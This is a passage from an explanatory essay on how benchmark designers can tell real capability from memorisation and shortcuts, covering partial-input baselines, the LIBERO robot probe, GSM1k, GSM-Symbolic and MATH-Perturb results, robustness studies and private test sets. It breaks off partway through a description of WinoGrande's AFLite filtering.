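Suppose a system is equally likely, before testing, to have a capability or to rely on a shortcut. Capable systems pass the ordinary test 90% of the time, and shortcut users pass it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passes is capable is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The pass has raised belief from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose the designer finds a condition that shortcut users pass just 20% of the time, while capable systems still pass 90% of the time. Starting again from even odds, a pass on this condition gives

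0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

A pass is stronger evidence of capability when the likelihood ratio is higher. This ratio is the pass rate of capable systems divided by the pass rate of systems that use a shortcut. It is 1.125 for the ordinary test and 4.5 for the new condition. A second ordinary test would add little evidence, because a shortcut that worked on the first will probably work on the second.

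The new condition also has to be fair to capable systems. If a confusing format cut their pass rate to 40%, the ratio would drop to 2, and a pass would imply only a 67% probability that the system has the capability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes such a mistake in research on dogs. In early studies, dogs failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container, and the researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container was distracting them.

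When a high score has several possible explanations other than capability, any that the benchmark doesn't rule out limit what a pass can show. Suppose that half of all systems are capable, a quarter have memorised the answers and a quarter rely on surface cues. Under a new test condition, capable systems pass 90% of the time, memorisers never pass, and cue users pass 80% of the time. The probability that a passing system is capable is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%, and a better control for memorisation cannot raise it.

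### Which condition covers which rival?

A multiple-choice test of whether a model understands pictures might give a picture, a question and four options in each item. If models use the pictures, they should do well on new items, and equally well when they have to write their own answers. They should do little better than chance without the picture, or with only the options.

The table shows where four rival explanations predict a different result than the capability does. A dash means that both predict the same result.

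| Rival | New items made the same way | Picture removed | Only the options shown | Free answers, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Score falls | Score stays high | Score stays high if the model recognises the options | — |
| Surface cues, such as longer right answers | — | Score stays high | Score stays high | Score falls |
| Partial input: the question gives the answer away | — | Score stays high | — | — |
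| General test-taking skill, such as eliminating absurd options | — | Score stays above chance | Score stays above chance | Score falls |

A benchmark that reports only its ordinary score fills in none of the table's cells. Adding new items tests for memorisation but not for the other rival explanations. The free-answer condition would miss a question such as "What colour is the banana?", which most models could answer without looking. Surface cues and test-taking skill predict much the same pattern in the table. To tell them apart, the designer could make all the options equally long and similar in style, which would lower scores more for a model that uses surface cues than for one that eliminates absurd answers.

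Comparisons with controls do not always give a clear result. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tested for memorisation by comparing benchmark tasks with matched control tasks. Models named file paths more accurately on the benchmark tasks, as memorisation predicts, but the main 95% intervals for the difference included zero. A second comparison, of how well models recovered specific lines of code, was inconclusive because the automatic scorer failed its validation check.

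### Removing part of the question

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each item. If it still scores well, the part it didn't see was not needed for that score. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, recall an early case from a benchmark of questions about images, where a model could get 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a" right by always answering yes. The benchmark's second version paired similar images that had different answers, so this no longer worked.

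HellaSwag, a popular benchmark of common-sense reasoning, gives a model the start of a short text and four possible endings. The right ending comes from a real text, and an early language model wrote the other three. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the benchmark's 10,042 public validation items, with and without the opening text. Eight had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and two had 32 billion.

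On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the opening text was removed. A model that depended entirely on the opening and guessed at random without it would repeat its choice only about 25% of the time. Replacing the opening with meaningless Latin filler produced a similar pattern.

When the researchers scored each ending by the probability the model assigned it, Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the larger models, was right on 84% of items with the opening and 62% without it. It was right both ways on 60% of items, only with the opening on 24%, and only without it on 2%. The opening raised its accuracy, but a large part of the score did not depend on it.

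Memorisation could also explain this, but then most of the unchanged choices should be right. For Pythia, one of the small models, 39% of all choices were unchanged and wrong, while 32% were unchanged and right. Chizhov and colleagues therefore doubt that contamination is the main cause.

Flaws in the endings are a more likely explanation. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to annotate the items. It marked at least one wrong ending as nonsensical in 84.5% of them, but the right ending in only 1.5%. Length may also reveal the right answer. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

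Chizhov and colleagues then released GoldenSwag, a filtered set of 1,525 items. They removed items with bad grammar, several good answers or answers of very different lengths, and items that at least seven of the ten models had solved without the opening. The small models did worse than chance on the remaining items without the opening, so the shortcut seemed to be gone.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. The options contained clues to the right answer that the model could learn to use.

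| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (picture questions) | 10% | 51% |

GoldenSwag did worse than the benchmark it was supposed to repair, and the filtering itself may have contributed. If designers remove the items on which untrained models rank the right ending first, an ending that those models rank low becomes more likely to be right, and a trained model can learn this. Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

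MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, which brought the number of options per question up to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the trained model's accuracy when shown only the options rose slightly.

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question removes any cues they contain. Chandak and colleagues had models write free answers, and a second model checked whether each matched a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), even when a small model did the matching. Multiple-choice results agreed with the checker at only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. However, free answers do not rule out memorisation, and the questions must be specific enough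 to have one answer.

### The robot that could not read

Jiang and colleagues applied the same approach to robotics, where benchmarks test policies, the programs that control a robot. LIBERO, the most widely reported of the five benchmarks they studied, tests whether a policy can make a simulated robot arm carry out written instructions. In March 2026, 79 papers reported results on it. Large models trained on text, images and robot data had the highest scores, so researchers took a high score to mean that a policy understood language and could handle a wide range of tasks.

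Their probe was a deliberately simple policy with about 90 million parameters. It had an image encoder and a small network that controlled the robot's movements, but no language encoder and no large-scale training on robot data. Each LIBERO task has a fixed instruction, so the probe received a task number instead of the instruction. It could learn only which movements went with which number, not what the instruction meant.

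| Benchmark | Probe | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, tested in a new scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

The probe came within a percentage point of the best result on three of LIBERO's four parts, and it beat OpenVLA, a well-known policy with 7 billion parameters, on all four. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of the probe during training and reported whichever scored best on the test. The final versions still averaged 95.1%, against 97.6% for the best ones. LIBERO's rules allow any team to select versions this way.

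The probe did much worse on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, which vary their objects and scenes more. This makes the LIBERO finding more convincing, because it shows that the probe is not simply an excellent policy. The probe scored zero on a fifth benchmark, SimplerEnv, but that result does not show whether a policy can manage without language. SimplerEnv's instructions do not come from a small fixed set, so the researchers had to give that version of the probe a text encoder.

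Jiang and colleagues then changed the test conditions but kept them within the range covered in training. CALVIN's training data has blocks starting in many positions, but the usual test always starts them in the same places. When they drew new starting positions from the training range, a policy called X-VLA went from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14, a drop of 1.03 (95% interval 0.89 to 1.16). Two other policies completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer tasks.

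A drop like this could mean that the policies had adapted to the particular test cases, or to the narrow conditions those cases shared. To tell these apart, the researchers generated new task sequences but left the blocks in their usual places. Scores moved by at most 0.11, so the narrow conditions were the problem. Redrawing LIBERO's starting states with its own generator also changed almost nothing, so a fresh sample from the same source would not have exposed its shortcut either.

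Different policies had different weaknesses. In one SimplerEnv task, the robot must put a green block on a yellow one. CogACT-Base, a weaker policy, succeeded 20.8% of the time, but only 9.7% when the instruction asked for yellow on green. X-VLA lost only 6.6 points from the same change, which could have been noise. But when the blocks started on top of other blocks rather than on the table, X-VLA fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, while CogACT-Base did not get worse. A benchmark with only one of these changes would have missed one policy's weakness.

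Some of the reported progress may also be noise. Most papers give only an average success rate, which often leaves readers unable to tell whether a gain is significant. Suppose policy A succeeds in 480 of 500 trials and policy B in 485 of the same 500. Let b be the number of trials in which only B succeeds, c the number in which only A succeeds, and n the total. In this simple case, the test statistic is

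Z = (b − c) / √[ (n / (n − 1)) × (b + c − (b − c)² / n) ]

If B succeeds on every trial where A does and on five others, Z is about 2.2, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.64 for a one-sided test. If A and B never fail on the same trial, b is 20, c is 15 and Z is only about 0.8. A and B each have the same average in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues called a gain provably significant if it would pass the test whatever the individual trial results were. Only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv met this standard, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The last two percentages are higher partly because fewer teams have reported scores on those benchmarks, so the gaps between successive records are larger. Gains that missed the standard may still be real, and publishing the result of every trial would settle many of these cases with little effort.

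### Does the full model use the shortcut?

A baseline that succeeds when given only part of the input shows that a shortcut exists, but not that other models use it. Chandak and colleagues accept this, as do Jiang and colleagues, who compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is poor evidence that someone can drive, although many people who pass can.

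In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. They gave 12 language models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the questions. All the models beat chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces (the step-by-step text that models write before answering) from three of the models.

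Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number, and these traces were more likely to end in a wrong answer. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question on ARC, their guess matched the meaning of the real one in 83% of the cases they got right, but only 9% of those they got wrong.

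A model that knows a lot of science can sometimes infer the question from the answer options, which weakens the prediction that a capable model should do no better than chance when it sees only the options. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* makes the general point that when results conflict with expectations, the measurement, the theory or both may be wrong.

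The traces passed three standard checks of whether they reflect how a model reached its answer, but Balepur and colleagues treat them only as "soft evidence". Memorisation could also produce the 83% figure, since a model that had seen an item in training might reconstruct its question from the options. None of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word, but the researchers could not rule out memorisation.

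*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, provides another reason to look at how a model succeeds. Models scored much higher on items they could answer from the options alone than on other items, but slightly lower on items the toolkit flagged for actual shortcuts. Deleting every item that a model could solve without the question would therefore remove many that were merely easy.

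Despite this objection, a successful baseline weakens the usual claim that a high score is evidence of a capability, because it shows that systems without the capability can get the same score. In the arithmetic above, it raises the pass rate of shortcut users, which makes a pass less informative even if no current model takes the shortcut. Models may also start taking it. As shash42 points out, once a benchmark becomes popular, both developers and training algorithms look for the easiest way to raise the score. The model that Chandak and colleagues used got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before training, and training raised this to 41%.

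Designers can test whether a model depends on a cue by changing the cue. One question that Balepur and colleagues studied was which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When a model saw only the options, it correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got it wrong. Making the same change with the question included would show whether the model still depends on the cue when it can see the question.

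### What if the list is incomplete?

No designer can think of every rival explanation, so a benchmark that seems free of shortcuts after one probe may still have one. The small probe failed completely on SimplerEnv, which suggested that the benchmark had no shortcut. But SimplerEnv does not restrict training data, and Jiang and colleagues trained four even smaller policies, one for each task, on 120 scripted demonstrations per task that they recorded in the simulator right next to the test positions. Together they succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, while X-VLA, with its broad training, had reported 92. The researchers tuned the demonstrations to get this result, so it shows that such a policy can exist but not how well the approach works in general.

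Chandak and colleagues likewise treat their classifier's accuracy from the options alone as a lower bound on how much the options give away, because a better classifier might find cues that theirs missed. Controls can therefore reveal a shortcut in a benchmark, but they can't prove that it has none.

Other sciences also work from incomplete lists of rival explanations. West and Thoemmes (2010), in *Campbell's and Rubin's perspectives on causal inference*, explain that Campbell asked researchers to address only plausible threats. He and his colleagues expanded their list over about 50 years, drawing largely on researchers' criticisms of one another's studies. A benchmark could improve in the same way if its designers published which rival explanations they had tested and let others propose more. Researchers could also use each new control to recheck old scores, provided the models were still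 available to run.

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that it only makes sense to say a model has a capability relative to a particular evaluator, so they do not try to rule out every other explanation for a high score. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a sequence counts as pseudorandom if a given class of observers cannot tell it from a truly random one. A coin toss, for example, is random enough for a person who is only watching, but not for one with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

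In their definition, an evaluator e puts questions to a system for several rounds, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. It then accepts the system if it judges it to be the real capability, μ, and otherwise rejects it. The evaluator cannot distinguish a model g from μ if

| P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. An ordinary benchmark is a weak evaluator by this standard. It picks a stored question and accepts the system if the answer matches, so any shortcut that produces the right labels will satisfy it. An evaluator that can also remove the picture, move the blocks or rewrite the options will reject more imitations.

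On this account, LIBERO scores support the claim that a policy can do LIBERO's tasks as LIBERO presents them. A claim that the policy understands instructions needs an evaluator that the probe would fail. Murty and colleagues conclude that the resources for evaluation should grow with those for building models, because a better-funded developer can find shortcuts that an older evaluator cannot detect. They do not work out how much more evaluation this would take, and they concede that a model that satisfies a whole class of evaluators may still encounter conditions in real use that none of them tried.

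## Which changes to a test separate a general capability from familiarity?

Designers can find out how much of a score comes from familiarity with the items, or with similar ones, by holding out a second set that differs from the known one and comparing the results. The explanations this comparison can rule out depend on how the two sets differ. For example, if designers only reword the old items, a model that has memorised the solution method will still pass.

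### Five levels of change

The bakery problem from earlier, with six trays of eight rolls and 31 sold, can illustrate the levels.

| Level | Example | Right answer | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh item from the same source | Lena reads 12 pages a day for five days. Her book has 90 pages. How many are left? | 30 | The model memorised particular items. |
| Reworded item | Customers buy 31 of the rolls on six trays of eight. How many does the baker still have? | 17 | The model depends on the exact wording. |
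| Changed numbers | The baker fills seven trays with nine rolls each and sells 25. | 38 | The model recognises the story and recalls its answer. |
| Changed structure: extra rule | The baker also gives away one roll for every ten sold. | 14 | The model repeats a memorised series of steps. |
| Changed structure: irrelevant fact | Five of the rolls are smaller than the rest. | 17 | The model uses every number it sees. |
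| Changed structure: contradiction | The baker sells 61 of these rolls. | None, as there are only 48 | The model calculates without checking that the story makes sense. |
| New task family | Three cakes need 20, 35 and 50 minutes in the oven. Two ovens hold one cake each. How soon can all three be ready? | 55 minutes | The model has practised one type of problem. |

The fresh item shares no numbers with the bakery problem and tells a different story. It still comes first, because a model that has practised thousands of "multiply, then subtract" stories can solve it by habit. Rewording an item or changing its numbers alters only one thing, so designers know what caused any change in the score.

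### A new draw from the same source

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's set of photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

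Recht and colleagues divided the difference in error between the old and new tests into three parts:

old error − new error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

The adaptivity gap comes from researchers tuning their models to the old pictures. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones, for instance by being harder. The sampling gap comes from chance, and with 10,000 pictures it could account for only about one percentage point.

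Each point of progress on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, so newer models tended to lose slightly less than older ones. If adaptivity were the main cause of the drop, newer models should have lost more, because researchers had tuned them to the old test for longer. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder.

They had tried to prevent this by measuring the share of crowd workers who accepted each picture's label and matching the new set to the old on that measure. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that some of the Flickr pictures matched the originals only because a small group of workers happened to approve them. Similarly, if someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the chosen coins have the same record as coins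 rigged to always land heads, even though they are fair.

With 40 workers per picture, Engstrom and colleagues found an average acceptance rate of 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Harder pictures therefore seem to account for about two-thirds of the drop, even though the researchers who collected the new pictures had controlled for difficulty.

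Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate test, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder for humans.

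Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But a model that had memorised some problems could still solve new ones. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k and still solved more than half of the new problems.

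Zhang and colleagues also tested two models that predate GSM8K and found little difference between the two sets. This is a useful control. If model A may have seen the old items and model B cannot have, then

familiarity effect ≈ (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

Here B's loss estimates how much harder the new items are. It works best if B is about as capable as A, but the two models Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, were much weaker than the ones under suspicion.

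### New numbers in an old problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Most models did better on the original problems than on a typical new set. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

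Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much each model's score varied, but this variation is weak evidence of a lack of understanding. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart, which they thought would not happen with a pupil who understood the mathematics. But a pupil who understood everything and made random slips on 20% of problems would show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets. The fall in the average score is more informative, though it was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

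In a clearer case, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Perturb* from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems split into training and test sets. They wrote a simple variant of each problem, usually by changing the numbers, so that the same method would still solve it.

| Model | Source of the problems | Original | Simple variant |
|---|---|---|---|
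| MetaMath-13B | Training part | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| MetaMath-13B | Test part | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| o1-mini | Training part | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| o1-mini | Test part | 94.8% | 97.4% |

The subtraction above also works with one model and two sets of problems, training and test. For MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, the familiarity effect is (32.3 − 7.3) − (5.2 − 7.8) = 27.6 points, so most of its success on the training problems came from having seen them. For o1-mini, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024, the effect is only 3.2 points, which could easily be chance. This comparison can miss familiarity if a model has seen both sets, and the test set has been public since 2021.

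### Why unlimited items may add little variety

A template can produce more problems than anyone could write by hand. If the bakery template has 50 possible values for each of its three numbers, it yields 125,000 problems. But the formula a × b − c solves all of them, so a model needs to learn only one procedure.

Dan Hendrycks, with Thomas Woodside, argues in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* that a random coefficient adds only one dimension of variation to a benchmark, however many values it can take. Word problems written by people vary in more ways because the writers choose different situations, relationships and questions. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that varying the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

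Standard sampling theory shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Suppose a benchmark has m templates with k versions each, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same template. The number of independent items that would give an equally precise score is

effective items = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates and 50 versions of each, or 5,000 items. If the correlation ρ between results on versions of the same template were 0.5, these would give about as much information as 196 independent items. Generating a million versions of each template would raise that figure only to 200, while doubling the number of templates would raise it to about 392. New numbers still help catch memorised answers, but a designer who wants a broader test needs new templates.

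### Changing what the solver has to do

Structural variation changes how a problem is built so that a learned procedure no longer solves it. Huang and colleagues wrote a second, hard variant of each of their 279 problems, keeping the text as close as possible to the original while ensuring that the original method would fail.

In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit beside both the first and the third. The second speaker must then be in the middle, so the chance falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noted the new condition, reduced it to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

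All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. O1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants, and 78.5% on the hard variants. If Huang and colleagues had changed only the numbers, they would have missed this weakness.

It is less clear how much of this 16-point drop comes from familiarity, because the hard variants also require more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorised techniques or assumptions that no longer applied. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as missed cases. O1-mini lost about as much on variants of the test problems (17 points) as on variants of the training problems (15 points), so remembering individual training problems is unlikely to be the main cause, though habits learned from many similar problems could be.

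Adding an irrelevant fact to a problem can disrupt the procedure for solving it without requiring any new mathematics. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such additions lowered every model's accuracy, in one case by more than 65%. Comparing the models with people would help to interpret this result, since school problems rarely mention a number for no reason and some pupils might also subtract the five.

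Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, returned to the same 100 problems with 4,473 new variants, which passed automatic checks that they had kept their meaning or, where intended, had become unanswerable. O4-mini, the strongest of the four models, solved 98% of the originals. It did almost as well, at 96% to 99%, when Golsefid reworded the problems, added typing errors, changed the layout or inserted irrelevant facts. (These scores give more weight to variants that changed more of the text.)

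O4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini noticed impossible premises only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. The instructions asked for a number, which may have encouraged this. But they don't fully explain it, because with the same instructions the models recognised over 90% of the problems that lacked essential information.

The weakest model, Phi-4-mini, detected 47% of the impossible premises, even though typing errors affected it far more than they affected the other models. A model that handles a larger change to a problem may therefore still fail on a smaller one, so designers can't test only the most demanding level and assume that a model that passes it will pass the others.

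New task families change a test more than any of these experiments did. If a model solves the bakery problem but not the oven problem, it may lack general mathematical reasoning, or it may only lack a skill that scheduling requires. Designers need a theory of the capability to decide which tasks should count as measuring it. The closest existing evidence comes from comparing separate benchmarks for the same ability. Diddee and colleagues found that such benchmarks sometimes rank models in partly opposite orders.

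### Do stronger models stop being sensitive?

Results like o4-mini's suggest that strong models may become robust without anyone working on robustness. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on six datasets, with 100 examples from each dataset and 24 ways of presenting each example. The presentations differed in wording, stray characters, worked examples and the randomness of the model's output, but not in meaning. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

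Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. Some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is rarely wrong has few chances to be inconsistent. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy would be right on all 24 presentations of an example about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). On a dataset of film reviews, however, models with accuracies of 95% to 97% gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the examples. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that once models master a task, they handle it reliably however it is presented, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

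*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found a similar pattern with 12,000 instructions, each worded 11 ways. Scores varied less for instructions with higher average scores, and the average explained 70% of the differences in variability. Again, some of this is automatic, since scores close to the maximum have little room to vary.

The relationship between accuracy and consistency is less reliable when researchers compare tasks of different difficulty or use other kinds of change. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on equivalent versions of mathematical statements. On easier theorems, more accurate models were more consistent (accuracy and inconsistency had a correlation of −0.965), but this pattern did not hold across difficulty levels.

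*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models as agents on multi-step tasks and found that models with identical scores under normal conditions could decline by very different amounts when conditions changed. Kimi K3 was the most robust model on one benchmark but only average on another. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so some of these differences may be noise. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific tasks and also found that the more accurate agent sometimes declined more. When researchers altered the data and statistical evidence, every model's accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points.

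Even small surface changes can matter. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about everyday physical common sense from 95% to 79%. The version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before answering lost an average of 15 points across tasks. Golsefid's typing errors caused no such drop for o4-mini, perhaps because Golsefid removed variants in which the errors had changed the meaning. Misspellings that nobody can decipher make a question harder for people too.

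Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to changes that preserve meaning, which resolves much of the apparent conflict. Consistent answers to a reworded question do not rule out memorisation, because a model may recognise the question in any wording. The results from *MATH-Perturb* suggest that sensitivity to structural changes also declines as models improve, but more slowly than sensitivity to rewording. On the hard variants, Llama 3.1 8B lost 73% of its original score, GPT-4o lost 41% and o1-mini lost 17%. Passing a test with reworded items is therefore little evidence that a strong model has a general capability, but passing one with structural changes is still informative.

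An average can also hide a few fragile solutions. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) looks only at problems that a model always solves in their original form. Each problem has up to seven types of rewrite, including a contradictory one, and the model's worst result determines the label:

largest drop = max over rewrites (original accuracy − accuracy on the rewrite)

A solution is robust if the largest drop from any type of rewrite is at most 10 percentage points, and spurious if it is at least 25. Using the largest drop means that a weakness exposed by only one type of rewrite still counts, but it also makes the label sensitive to bad luck unless the model attempts each rewrite many times.

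### Right every time

People usually expect a model to answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this expectation. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or layout.

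Eighteen recent models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that four of the six answers, drawn at random, would all be right. If a model is right c times out of six, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that is right five times out of six scores 5/15, or one-third. Multiplying the results for a family's four questions gives the probability of 16 right answers out of 16. A single mistake in 24 attempts can therefore reduce a family's score from 1 to one-third.

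The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average score for whole families was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

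The gap between 97% and 86% does not by itself show that models rely on familiarity. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. The original questions were also newly written, so comparing them with their variants does not compare familiar items with unfamiliar ones. As expected, the leading models did about equally well on both.

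The wrong answers contained more direct evidence of familiarity. In about 8% of them, the model accepted a false premise or answered a well-known version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition. Misread pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. These percentages are approximate because another model classified the errors.

The human comparison is also incomplete. Four people attempted each original question once and answered 90.8% correctly. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat a question. A person with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time, so the benchmark does not show that people are more consistent than models.

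Kelly and colleagues also selected questions and variants that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the results do not describe everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after this selection, so the questions are less likely to target those models' particular weaknesses.

Variants of equal difficulty are hard to write, as one family of four questions illustrates. Reviewers had judged all four to follow the same logic, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same spatial question. Together, the 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. The spatial question was evidently harder for models, for reasons the reviewers did not see.

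Testing people on the variants might not have revealed this either. Across 19 types of question, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for models (correlation −0.64). Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to make models fail, so the correlation may not hold for other questions. It still suggests that equal human scores, the control used for GSM1k, do not guarantee equal difficulty for a model. Comparing models with different exposure to the old items, as in the subtraction above, avoids this problem.

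### A private test is not necessarily a new one

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld 432 to limit contamination. But the private questions are the same types as the public ones, and models rank almost exactly the same on the published sample as on the full set (a correlation of 0.97). A developer could study the public questions, write thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The model's private score would then rise even if no private questions had leaked, and the improvement might not extend beyond those types of question.

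In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo points out that ImageNet models kept their order on a new, harder test set for the same task, but that this does not show that rankings hold when some developers train for the test more than others.

Keeping test items private therefore guards against memorisation, but a test also needs a new structure to guard against practised procedures. Testing can expose private items. To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies running those models, so they kept some in reserve in case the rest leaked. A new structure stops being new once developers know about it, even if they never see the test items. To guard against both memorisation and practice, a designer has to keep whole types of problem private and replace them after they become known.

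## What do adversarial items and scoring audits add?

New items can also contain surface cues, and a faulty grader can give credit for work the model didn't do. Adversarial controls are designed to block or expose these shortcuts. Some remove or replace items that a model can solve by using a shortcut. Others check the whole scoring procedure, which matters most for agents (AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps).

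### Filtering out items that give themselves away

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about pronouns. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the solver must say what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, language models scored about 90% on variants of the set. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had common sense or were using cues that the puzzles' writers had included by accident.

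They had crowd workers write 77,000 questions in similar pairs, and other workers accepted 68% of these as valid. An algorithm called AFLite then filtered the questions:

1. Train RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
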